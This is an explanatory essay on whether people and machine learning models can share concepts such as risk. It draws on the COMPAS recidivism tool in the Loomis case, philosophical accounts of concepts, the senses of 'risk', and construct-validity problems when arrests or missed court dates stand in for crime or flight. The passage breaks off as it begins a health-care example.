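# Whether people and machine learning models can share concepts such as risk and fairness

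## What it would mean for a person and a model to share a concept

Two people share a concept when they can think about the same thing and understand each other when they talk about it. Whether a person and a machine learning model can share one is a question in the philosophy of mind and language. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rule from recorded examples instead of following a rule that somebody wrote out. The question matters in practice because courts and banks use models whose outputs contain ordinary words such as "high risk", and people act on those words. The human concept of risk carries social associations that people learn from living among others, including danger, blame, a duty to prevent harm, and sometimes a racial group. A model that outputs the word may have none of these associations. Fairness raises a similar problem, because programmers have to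 give a model a formal definition of something that people mostly judge without one.

### A judge reads "high risk"

The State of Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a presentence report with a score sheet from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial American tool for estimating recidivism, the likelihood that an offender will commit further crimes. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sheet rated his risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism on scales of one to ten, and all three scores were high. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual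 who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis challenged the use of the score and lost. By then the judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so the case is poor evidence that the score harmed Loomis and is of interest for its wording instead.

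The bars were about recidivism, and the judge spoke of risk to the community. One question is whether the two phrases have the same reference, or pick out the same property in the world. According to the presentence report, the scores predict whether people with a similar history of offending are more or less likely to commit another crime after release. "Risk to the community" might mean that, or it might mean the chance that Loomis himself would hurt somebody. A habitual shoplifter, for example, is likely to commit another crime but much less likely to hurt somebody.

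Whether the judge and the tool connect the same beliefs with "high risk" is a separate question. The judge assumed that Loomis had at least some involvement in the conduct behind the shooting charges and treated that involvement as a serious aggravating factor, but nothing in the tool's bar chart corresponds to this.

The conclusions a judge draws from the scores also matter. The presentence report warned that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin added that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It also quoted a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high on the violence bar even without ever having committed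 a violent offence. A judge who takes a tall bar as a sign of past violence therefore draws a false conclusion, whatever the bar refers to. But a judge who knows only that about half the people with such bars are arrested again can use the figure sensibly without any view on what "risk" means.

### Reference, cognitive significance and conception

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, writing on whether chatbots could understand human language, distinguishes three ways concepts can differ. One is content, by which he means reference. An American and an English person who both say "football" usually mean different games, so using the same word does not give them the same concept.

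Two concepts have the same cognitive significance if the thinker takes it as obvious, without having to work it out, that they are about the same thing. An example from Brian Loar shows that concepts can refer to the same thing and still differ in cognitive significance. Two people are watching a man on television who also rides their train every morning, but neither has noticed that he is the same man. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other takes the remark to be about the man on the train. They misunderstand each other even though both are thinking of the same person.

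A conception is the information a thinker connects with a concept, including beliefs, remembered examples and a picture of the typical case. A mechanic's conception of a clutch is far richer than a commuter's, yet the commuter understands when the mechanic says the clutch has failed. Conceptions change all the time; learning what a new clutch costs gives the commuter a fuller conception of the same part.

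In the Loomis case, danger and blame, like social associations generally, belong to the judge's conception of high risk. Whether the judge and the score sheet use the term for the same property is a question of reference. The common wording can do harm through its cognitive significance, because a judge who sees familiar English words on a sheet has no prompt to ask whether they are about what he has in mind. A judge who misreads a score may be taking two properties for one, which is the reverse of the mistake Loar's viewers make when they take one man for two.

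People can share a concept even when their conceptions of it differ widely. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge (1979), whose *Individualism and the mental* describes a man with many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. The natural reading is that his belief was about arthritis, the same condition the doctor had in mind. If he had been thinking of a private category that included thigh pains, the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

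Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, pains and words, in a community where doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. There his sentence would not be a mistake. Burge holds that in this case the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word does not mean arthritis in his community and no other word he knows does. The man is the same internally in both cases but his beliefs differ, so the difference must come from how the people around him use the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the resulting view social externalism: what a person's beliefs and intentions are about depends essentially on the norms of that person's social environment.

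One objection is that the patient has his own "arthritis" concept, wider than the doctor's, and that what he says of his thigh is true in that sense. His behaviour counts against this, since he takes the doctor's remark as a correction and does not answer that he meant something else. Michael McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that neither this thought experiment nor a second type that Burge offers shows that every ascription of belief depends on the believer's social and linguistic surroundings. The case of the judge and the score sheet, though, needs only the more modest half of Burge's result, that being wrong about a thing, or knowing little about it, does not by itself change which thing one is thinking about.

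The same choice of descriptions comes up with machines. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier as having learned the label "wolf" to mean the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Someone persuaded by Burge might answer that the label still meant wolf, because it came from people who use it for wolves, and that the classifier was bad at spotting them. But Burge's patient speaks English and defers to his doctor, and COMPAS does neither. If its output refers to anything, the explanation has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from the way such a tool is made.

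### How a risk score is produced

A risk model learns from records of past cases, such as borrowers or offenders. Each record contains facts about one person and the outcome the model is supposed to learn to predict, which is called the target variable. Training is the search for a rule that predicts the outcome from the facts with as little error as possible.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an invented system, SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550 on a scale that runs to 1,000. SmartCredit begins as a general network of small mathematical functions joined by connections with adjustable weights. Its programmers feed it old credit cases from a database of millions and compare each output with the score that a human assessor once gave that person. After each comparison, the program adjusts its weights slightly to reduce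 the error, and over many rounds its outputs approach the assessors' scores. The network's input for Lucie is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, including one for her Twitter followers. The bank tells her that the same network, given other training data, could have ended up estimating political affiliation or favourite films. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't make 550 a fact about credit.

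COMPAS is a simpler thing. The company Northpointe first developed it in 1998, for use in placing, supervising and treating offenders, and Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. The information comes from the criminal file and from the defendant. In Broward County, Florida, as the news organisation ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they were booked into jail. The target variable for the original general recidivism scale, according to Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), was a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years of the assessment. The violent recidivism scale is a weighted sum of five items:

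score = −w₁ × (age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocational and educational problems) + w₅ × (history of non-compliance)

Each weight reflects how strongly the item correlated with later offences against the person in Northpointe's data. The company keeps the weights secret. The minus signs mean that being younger raises the score, and the effect is large. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives the example of a man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence put him in the top tenth for history of violence. He scores 3 out of 10 for risk of future violence. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would score 8. The sum does not include the current offence, so on the guide's account the shooting that influenced Loomis's judge would not have affected the violence bar.

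On the general scale, the sum ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 in a reference group of 7,381 offenders. The software gives each sum a rank from 1 to 10 by comparing it with such a group. Ranks 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". In that reference group, any sum above about 0.2 was labelled "high". People choose these cut-offs, and the labels vary with the scale. A sample sheet from Northpointe labels risks Low, Medium and High, but it labels needs such as substance abuse Unlikely, Probable and Highly Probable. By the guide's cut-offs, a 5 is "medium" for recidivism but "highly probable" for substance abuse.

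Scores that stand for probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the outcome happens. For example, a model that gives 100 people a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest and another 100 people a 60 per cent chance is well calibrated if about 30 people in the first group and about 60 in the second are later arrested. A model can rank people correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If every score were halved, the model would still rate the second group as riskier, but its probabilities would be wrong. Calibration also depends on which outcome is being predicted. If only 6 of the 30 arrests and 12 of the 60 were for violence, the original scores would be accurate for arrest but five times too high for violence. A judge who took "risk" to mean "risk of violence" would then overestimate that risk, even though the model was well calibrated for arrest.

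New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services tested the COMPAS recidivism scale on probation cases in a 2012 study and found that actual and expected rearrest rates were close across the ten score levels. The actual rate was 16.9 per cent for people in the low category, 32.7 per cent for medium and 53.8 per cent for high. Nearly half of the people labelled "high" therefore had no new arrest in the study.

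### Tabular models and language models

COMPAS and SmartCredit are both tabular risk models, which turn a fixed list of recorded facts about a person into a score and don't process language. These models clearly lack the judge's social associations. The words "high risk" are not part of the weighted sum. A designer added them as a label for the output, and could have used "category C" instead without changing any scores.

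The scores can still reflect social patterns. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted studies that raise concerns about how the risk factors in COMPAS correlate with race, and such a correlation can raise the scores of a whole group. This is serious for fairness, but it differs from an association in a person's conception of risk. A judge who links "high risk" with a racial group has a habit of thought about the phrase, while COMPAS applies a coefficient to age at first arrest.

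A language model learns how people use words from large amounts of text, presumably including which words tend to appear near "high risk" in news reports and court opinions. This casts doubt on the claim that the model lacks the associations people have with the phrase, but the claim that it has them is doubtful too. Rane and colleagues deny that fluent English is enough to show that a system such as ChatGPT means by its words what people mean. They rely on W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and the speaker's behaviour fits all of these equally well. They argue that a claim of mutual understanding should be based on a shared conceptual structure.

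Quine's problem applies to human speakers as much as to machines, so it cannot by itself show that language models lack human concepts. Rane and colleagues attribute the difference between people and models to experience. On their account, two people can trust each other's use of "apple" because they have similar bodily, social and linguistic experience behind it. A model trained only on text has a great deal of linguistic experience, only second-hand social experience and no bodily experience. Butlin thinks that a chatbot with a real-world task, such as medical triage, could still share human concepts. The argument from missing associations may work against COMPAS, but it does not apply unchanged to a language model that drafts the presentence report in prose, because the model would generate the words "high risk" itself.

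## What people mean by "risk"

People use the word "risk" in several ways, so whether a model shares the human concept depends partly on which meaning is intended. According to a speech quoted by the philosophers O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author pick a definition and explain it clearly.

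### The main senses of the word

Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Risk* (2007), lists five senses that are common across disciplines:

- An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Lung cancer is one of the risks that smokers face.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
- The probability of the event. A smoker's risk of losing years of life to a smoking-related disease is about 50 per cent.
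- The expected cost of the event, meaning its probability multiplied by some measure of how bad it is. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 200 people is a risk of two deaths.
- The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Betting on a fair die is a decision "under risk". If the probabilities are unknown, decision theorists call it a decision "under uncertainty".

A judge who calls a defendant "a risk to the community" is using the word to mean a possible cause of harm. A recidivism score is closer to the probability sense, although a rank from 1 to 10 is not itself a probability. Because the word has both senses, people can easily slip from "this man's chance of a new arrest is high" to "this man is a risk".

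The expected-cost sense entered risk analysis in 1975 with an American study of nuclear reactor safety, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Some analysts regard it as the only correct one. But Hansson cites linguistic evidence that technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical contexts. A definition in a tool's manual may therefore do little to change what a judge understands by the label.

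In 2009, Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn proposed a broader definition of risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the uncertainty about, and the severity of, an activity's consequences for "something that humans value". Unlike expected cost, this definition keeps uncertainty and severity separate, and the uncertainty includes the assessor's own ignorance. If one estimate of 20 per cent is based on thousands of similar cases and another on a handful, the expected cost is the same in both, but the assessor knows much less in the second. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range of probabilities in such cases and stating how strong the evidence is. In the research they reviewed on the fairness of hiring tools, 75 per cent of results had no estimate of variability.

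Aven and Renn's definition of risk mentions value, which matters for a comparison with machines because COMPAS doesn't value anything. If its output is about risk in their sense, the valuing has to come from people, such as those who chose to predict new offences instead of new jobs.

### Core and peripheral forms

O'Sullivan and Mace try to explain why a single concept should take several forms by asking what people need it for. Their answer is that it helps people make decisions that reduce harm or loss when they don't know what will happen. Their typical case is a woman deciding whether to run a marathon. She has no sign of heart disease, so her death from a cardiac arrest would call for a special explanation. In the core form of the concept, this makes the risk low, and she can work that out without statistics. If she knows that a parent has a heritable heart condition, her death would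 be less puzzling and the risk is higher, though the probability is still small, at about 0.05 per cent on O'Sullivan and Mace's rough figures.

A city council deciding whether to hold the marathon should instead think about probability, which O'Sullivan and Mace place at the periphery of the concept of risk. With 10,000 runners and about one death per 100,000, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will die, even though each death would be surprising. At the outer periphery they place a form of risk that does not depend on what anyone knows, only on how little the world would have to change for the event to happen. An undetected asteroid on course for Earth is a high risk in this sense.

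A recidivism score seems to measure the council's kind of risk, since it comes from rates in a population. A judge sentencing one man may be asking the marathon runner's question, which is whether a new offence would be surprising given what the court knows about him. Martin Smith, whose work O'Sullivan and Mace build on, imagines a court whose only evidence against a man is that 99 of the 100 people in his group are guilty. If he turned out to be the innocent one, that would need no explanation. Smith thinks this is why statistics alone cannot justify a conviction, however likely they make guilt.

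But a judge hears many cases and acts for a whole community, so the judge's position is more like the council's. Some survey evidence also counts against the theory. Philip Ebert, Smith and Ian Durbach asked non-philosophers about two bombs, each with a one in 14 million chance of exploding. One would explode after a particular lottery draw, and the other after three freak events in a row. If risk depends on what would be surprising, the lottery bomb should seem riskier. Respondents tended to prefer facing the other bomb, but they also tended to judge the two equally risky, as the probability sense implies.

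### How the associations of "risk" have changed

*A brief history of risk* (Li, Hills and Hertwig, 2020) traces the word through Google's collection of more than 8 million digitised books by counting which words appear within a few words of it. English books now use "risk" about four times as often as in the 1950s. To measure tone, the paper averages present-day readers' pleasantness ratings of these nearby words. In the early 1800s the words near "risk" were more pleasant than those near "danger", "fear", "hazard" or "death", but by the end of the twentieth century they were less pleasant than those near "danger", "hazard" or "death".

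Li and colleagues also compared each word's typical neighbours in 1820 and 2000 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. "Risk" scored 0.36, against 0.61 for "danger", 0.58 for "fear" and 0.56 for "hazard". Google's collection contains a growing share of academic writing, which could distort the result, so they repeated the comparison in a smaller collection with a steady mix of genres. "Risk" again changed most, with a score of 0.42. In that collection, its nearest neighbours in 1820 included "danger", "loss" and "expense". By 2000 they were mostly medical or statistical words, such as "cancer", "diabetes" and "rate".

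The method measures the contexts in which a word appears, which are only indirect evidence of what speakers mean by it. For example, "risk factors for cancer" puts the word near an unpleasant one even in a dry statistical sentence. The history also contains little about courts. The main topics that Li and colleagues found around the word were war, nuclear technology, illness, the economy and the management of social risks. They also found a legal topic in *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, but it was only weakly connected with "risk".

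Asking people directly gives a more mixed picture. Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, asked 1,205 Germans aged 17 to 87 for five words that "risk" brought to mind, then for five more that each of those words brought to mind. They grouped the first answers by how similar their follow-up words were.

| Group of associations | Examples | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
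| Threat | danger, fear, loss, accident | 37.5% |
| Fortune | money, profit, fun, health | 30.4% |
| Activity | driving, motorcycle, smoking | 16.2% |
| Investment | shares, stock exchange, gambling | 10.5% |
| Analysis | ponder, decision, assessment | 5.4% |

Of the participants, 43.4 per cent answered "danger", by far the most common answer. Women and older people gave more answers from the threat group and fewer from the fortune group than men and younger people. In existing data from English speakers, fortune came first with 37.9 per cent and threat second with 29.6 per cent. These differences were somewhat related to how willing people said they were to take risks, but the five groups explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation.

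Wulff and Mata also compared people's associations with those a computer extracts from large bodies of text. The text associations were mostly about bad outcomes and uncertainty, while people also mentioned "reward". A model that learns from text may therefore acquire more negative associations than people have, although Wulff and Mata didn't test a conversational language model.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

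Associations can also affect how much risk people see. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies and then rate each on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, new, catastrophic and dreaded its risk was. The ratings fell along two dimensions. Dread risks were catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risks were new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) assumes that well-intended safety policies may fail if regulators do not understand how the public thinks about hazards.

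Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online, dropping eight for failing attention checks. Participants ranked the risks in almost the same order as before, and dread had more influence. They gave the item they judged least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Handguns averaged 77, nuclear power 64, smoking 56 and motor vehicles 50. Although asked to consider the risk of dying, participants rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, which kill and injure far more people every year.

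The participants may have been wrong about the number of deaths, or they may have been judging something else. The rankings alone don't show which. Hansson's entry supports the second explanation. It describes such judgements as attitudes to how serious a danger is, which depend on matters such as control as well as on estimated frequency.

### Dangerousness, blame and race in criminal justice

None of the 30 items was a person, so applying these findings to defendants means extrapolating, which is plausible for violent crime. The victim of an assault doesn't choose the danger, may be unable to control it, and fears it in a way few people fear shoplifting. If dread raises perceived risk here too, a judge may take "high risk" to mean "dangerous" even when the score covers any new offence.

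Risk is also linked with blame, because a sentencing judge has to decide both what a person deserves and what he may do next, and a criminal record bears on both. Each earlier conviction tends to raise the estimated chance of a new offence and to make the court less forgiving. Being young, however, raises a COMPAS score but is usually a reason to blame somebody less. A judge who treats the score as a measure of blame would therefore count a young man's age against him in both the prediction and the punishment.

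The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that risk has become a proxy for race in American criminal justice. He says prediction tools have come to rely heavily on prior criminal history, which now correlates with race because Black Americans are heavily over-represented among people with criminal records. Sorting prisoners by risk therefore partly sorts them by race, even if the tool isn't given their race. He concludes that using risk scores to decide whom to release would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons.

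The main reply is that a criminal record can correlate with race without being a stand-in for it. Suppose that people with three previous arrests are rearrested equally often whatever their race. The record then gives a judge information that race does not. Harcourt's defenders can answer that rearrest figures reflect where police look as well as who offends. His conclusion about prisons does not depend on who is right about this. Even an accurate tool will keep more Black prisoners inside if their average scores are higher. Whether the imbalance gets worse also depends on how officials chose whom to release before they had the tool.

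Harcourt's argument is about what goes into scores and leaves open whether the phrase "high risk" makes a judge think of a racial group. People who often see high scores beside Black defendants' names could come to associate the phrase with race. None of Wulff and Mata's groups is about race or crime, but Wulff and Mata asked Germans about the single word "risk", so their results are poor evidence about what an American judge thinks when reading "high-risk offender".

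### Two defendants with the same percentage

Suppose two defendants, Carter and Doyle, each have a 20 per cent chance of being arrested again within two years. Carter's arrest would be for shoplifting and Doyle's for assault. Neither is likely to be arrested for anything else, and the two estimates are equally reliable.

If risk means probability, Carter and Doyle are equally risky. If it means expected harm, it also depends on how bad each offence is. Suppose a theft from a shop counts as 1 and an assault as 20. Carter's risk is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and Doyle's is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Even if Carter were certain to steal again, Carter's risk would be only 1, still lower than Doyle's. The figure of 20 is a judgement about how much injuries matter compared with stolen goods, and it does not appear in arrest records. Aven and Renn's definition also makes Doyle the higher risk for anyone who cares more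 about injuries than about stolen goods.

The other senses on Hansson's list do not rank the two men. A shoplifting and an assault are different unwanted events, and each man is a possible cause of one of them. The sense involving known probabilities describes the judge's position, which is the same in both cases.

O'Sullivan and Mace's core form can even rank Carter as the higher risk. If he has a dozen convictions for shoplifting and Doyle has one old conviction for assault, another arrest would surprise nobody in Carter's case but might need some explaining in Doyle's. Doyle could be the higher risk on the form that doesn't depend on what anyone knows if he is about to move in next door to the man he once attacked, even if the court doesn't know about the move.

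So a judge who says Doyle is the higher risk and an analyst who says the two are equal may agree on all the facts but use "risk" to refer to different properties.

### Which associations change what the word applies to

Some associations help determine which cases count as "high risk", while others affect only how people feel about those cases. One way to tell them apart is to keep the facts of a case fixed, remove the association, and ask whether a competent speaker would still call the case "high risk".

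People usually use the word "risk" only for unwanted events. Nobody in a courtroom would say that a defendant has a high risk of finding a job. Investing is a partial exception, because economists use "risk" for variation in returns, including gains. The severity of the event matters when "risk" means expected cost, and in much ordinary talk. Most people would not call a man a high-risk offender because he is very likely to drop litter again. Severity makes no difference when "risk" means only probability.

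Danger is less central to risk than its place at the top of Wulff and Mata's list suggests. O'Sullivan and Mace point out that taking the bus to the airport can be too risky when a flight is at stake, though nobody is in danger. A defendant can also be at high risk of missing a court date without being dangerous to anyone. It is harder to tell whether dread is part of what people mean by "risk". If people rate nuclear power as riskier than cars because they misjudge how many people each kills, dread distorts their estimates but doesn't change what the word means. If they would still rate it as riskier after seeing the figures, dread is part of what they are judging.

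Calling someone "high risk" may suggest blame, but blame isn't part of what the phrase means. A judge who learns that a defendant's score is high mainly because he is 19 may blame him less, but has no reason to stop calling him high risk. Race, too, may be associated with the phrase in the judge's mind without being part of its meaning. If two defendants differ only in race and someone calls just one of them high risk, other speakers will treat that as a mistake or a prejudice, not as a second meaning of the phrase. Race can still influence who gets the label through arrest records, as Harcourt argues.

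The duty to prevent harm is hard to classify as either part of the concept of risk or colouring. Removing it would not change any defendant's chance of arrest or the harm he might do, which suggests it is colouring. But if O'Sullivan and Mace are right that the concept exists to guide decisions, someone who sorted cases correctly but saw no reason to act on any of them would miss the purpose of calling them risks. Philosophers who count "risky" as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, would say much the same.

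## What a risk model is trained to predict

A risk model can learn only from recorded outcomes, whatever a judge means by "risk". Police record arrests, courts record missed hearings and insurers record payments, but nobody records dangerousness directly, so the model's designers choose an outcome like these as the target variable. The output is then often named after the quality they originally wanted to know about.

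### From a quality to a recorded outcome

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quality they want to measure but can't observe, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from mismatches between a construct and the recorded quantity that stands in for it.

They start with height, which is easy to measure. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error:

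reading = true height + error

If the errors average out to zero, the average of many readings gets closer to the true height as more readings are added. Heights on dating websites break this assumption because both men and women overstate them. Men do it more often and by more, so even an average over thousands of profiles is too high for both sexes, and further off for men.

Nobody can measure social status directly, but a researcher can use income as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. This assumes that status correlates with income and that the income figure is right. The first assumption fails for a wealthy artist who earns little. The second failed in Universal Credit, a British benefits system, which added up the wages that arrived within a rolling month. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could treat the two monthly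 wages as one month's income of £2,000 and cut the person's benefit.

For a recidivism score, the steps from the construct to the label are roughly these:

1. A court wants to know how dangerous a defendant is.
2. The designers narrow the question to whether the defendant will commit another crime.
3. They set a time limit, such as two years.
4. Because many crimes never come to light, they count new arrests instead of new crimes.
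5. A program searches past records for the rule that best predicts those arrests.
6. The designers divide the scores into bands and call the top band "high risk".

A larger set of arrest records improves the fifth step but can't show whether counting arrests was a good idea. The fourth step is also easy to overlook. Northpointe's 2012 guide describes the target of the general COMPAS scale as a new offence, but the COMPAS documentation that Jacobs and Wallach quote defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years".

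The facts that go into a score can raise the same problem. Jacobs and Wallach list criminal associates among COMPAS's inputs, and a COMPAS questionnaire for probation cases in New York included the answer that an offender is not a gang member "but associates with gang members". Both a barber with gang members among his customers and a man who drives them to burglaries might get this answer. The designers presumably want to know whether a person's friends draw him into crime. Asking that directly would help a little, but people would disagree about what counts as drawing somebody in. A person's age at first arrest is much easier to record consistently.

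We also can't tell from the records which construct they measure. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the tools that courts now use for bail, sentencing and parole to statistical methods that reformers proposed in the 1920s. Stevenson and Cox argue that these methods grew out of eugenic criminology, which held that most crime came from an inferior class of people, tainted from birth. A designer today who thinks that crime comes mainly from unemployment and addiction could train a model on the same arrest records, and a good fit to them wouldn't show which theory was right.

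### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive and a barista should differ in social status. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out undetected crimes and include false arrests. |
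| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? | A model gave a low score to a teacher whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praised her. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct by mistake? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that its designers left out of it? | A measure of height should give some idea of weight. |
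| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | People of lower social status tend to have worse health. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers teach to the test if test scores decide whether they keep their jobs. |

A measure should also be reliable, which means that it should give similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. A model that rated New York teachers by their pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, who had taught for more than 26 years, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much.

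Machine learning researchers usually test a model by checking how well it predicts the target variable for people whose records it hasn't seen. A recidivism model that passes this test predicts arrests well, but the test doesn't check whether arrests are a good measure of crime, which is a question of content validity. Comparing the model with its competitors may not help either. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that also count arrests, and the agreement would hide the weakness they share.

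Researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's list to examine language models serving as judges in evaluations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still receives little attention in evaluations of AI systems. A language model trained to predict arrests will have the same problem as COMPAS.

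### New offences and new arrests

A made-up example shows how much can depend on the choice between offences and arrests. Suppose that courts release 1,000 defendants in Northside and 1,000 in Southside, and that 200 people in each place commit one new offence within two years. Police arrest half of the offenders in Northside but only a quarter in Southside. Assume also that police never arrest anybody who hasn't offended. The arrest rates are then:

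Northside: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

Southside: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

A model calibrated to arrests gives the average Northside defendant a score of 10 per cent and the average Southside defendant 5 per cent. Both figures are accurate for arrests. A judge who reads them as chances of a new crime will conclude that Northside defendants are twice as likely to offend, although the two groups behave the same way.

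Equal scores mislead too. Take a group of defendants from each place who all score 10 per cent. Dividing by the chance that an offence leads to an arrest gives the offence rates:

Northside: 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20

Southside: 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40

So the same score corresponds to offence rates of both 20 and 40 per cent. The scores can also rank defendants in the wrong order. A Southside defendant with a 30 per cent chance of offending scores 7.5 per cent, lower than a Northside defendant with a 20 per cent chance.

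No calibration test on arrest records would reveal any of this, because the scores match the arrests in both places. The corrections above require knowing the share of offences that lead to arrest, which the example gives but which somebody would have to estimate from another source in real life. They are also correct only if there are no wrongful arrests. If Northside's police also arrested 2 per cent of the people who had committed no offence, the arrest rate there would be 11.6 per cent, and dividing it by a half would overstate the offence rate.

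Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a tool trained on arrests can only make racist policing worse. The example supports them if Northside is a mostly Black district that police watch more closely, since people there get higher scores for the same conduct. The size of this effect for a given crime depends on how much the chance of arrest differs between groups, and it may differ less for offences that victims nearly always report. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 1*, a statement on the data behind risk tools, calls for a second source of truth to correct criminal justice records and a way to tell whether the correction has worked. It adds that the organisation knows of no existing tool built this way. Counting convictions instead of arrests would remove some wrongful arrests, but it would also bring in the decisions of prosecutors and juries and still miss crimes that police never discover.

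### Flight and missed court dates

Before a trial, courts often want to know whether a defendant will run away. Gouldin (2018), in *Defining Flight Risk*, argues that judges, scholars and reformers use "flight risk" for something much broader, the risk that a defendant will miss a court date for any reason. She divides the people who miss court into three groups:

- People who flee the jurisdiction.
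- People who stay in the area but actively and persistently avoid court.
- People who stay and miss a date in a way that is easier to prevent and costs the court less, for example because they forgot it.

The risk tools that Gouldin examined treat all missed court dates alike. A reminder might be enough for someone who forgets dates, but it would not stop someone who plans to leave the country.

In American data on felony defendants from 2009, 17 per cent of those released before trial missed at least one court date, but only 3 per cent were still missing after a year. A judge who took a 17 per cent chance of non-appearance as the chance of a lasting disappearance would overestimate that risk more than fivefold. The 3 per cent doesn't measure flight either, since it includes anyone who hid at a cousin's house for a year but not someone who left the state and was back in court after ten months.

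The error may also change who looks riskiest. Among defendants released in 2009, those charged with murder missed court least often (5 per cent) and those charged with motor vehicle theft most often (28 per cent). Yet a person facing decades in prison has a stronger reason to flee than a car thief. A model that ranks people correctly by missed dates could therefore rank them badly by flight. The figures don't show how many people in either group fled, however, and judges presumably release only the murder defendants they trust most.

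Courts record missed dates in different ways. In some places, a defendant who misses a date immediately gets a "failure to appear" on his record. In others, somebody calls the family and gives him another chance, and the failure counts only if the court issues a warrant. Two people who behave identically can thus have different records. Gouldin finds that earlier failures to appear are becoming the main factor in a defendant's non-appearance score, so these differences affect later scores as well as the target variable. The reason for a missed date can matter in law even where it doesn't affect the score. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes*, more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions allow, at least on paper, consideration of the circumstances and intent behind a missed date.

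Gouldin notes that the tools refer to "appearance" and don't mention flight. Judges call the result a flight risk anyway, so an accurate label on the output doesn't by itself prevent the mistake.

### Medical need and medical spending

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was meant to measure how much each patient would benefit. The designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most and would also cost the most, so the software predicted future spending.

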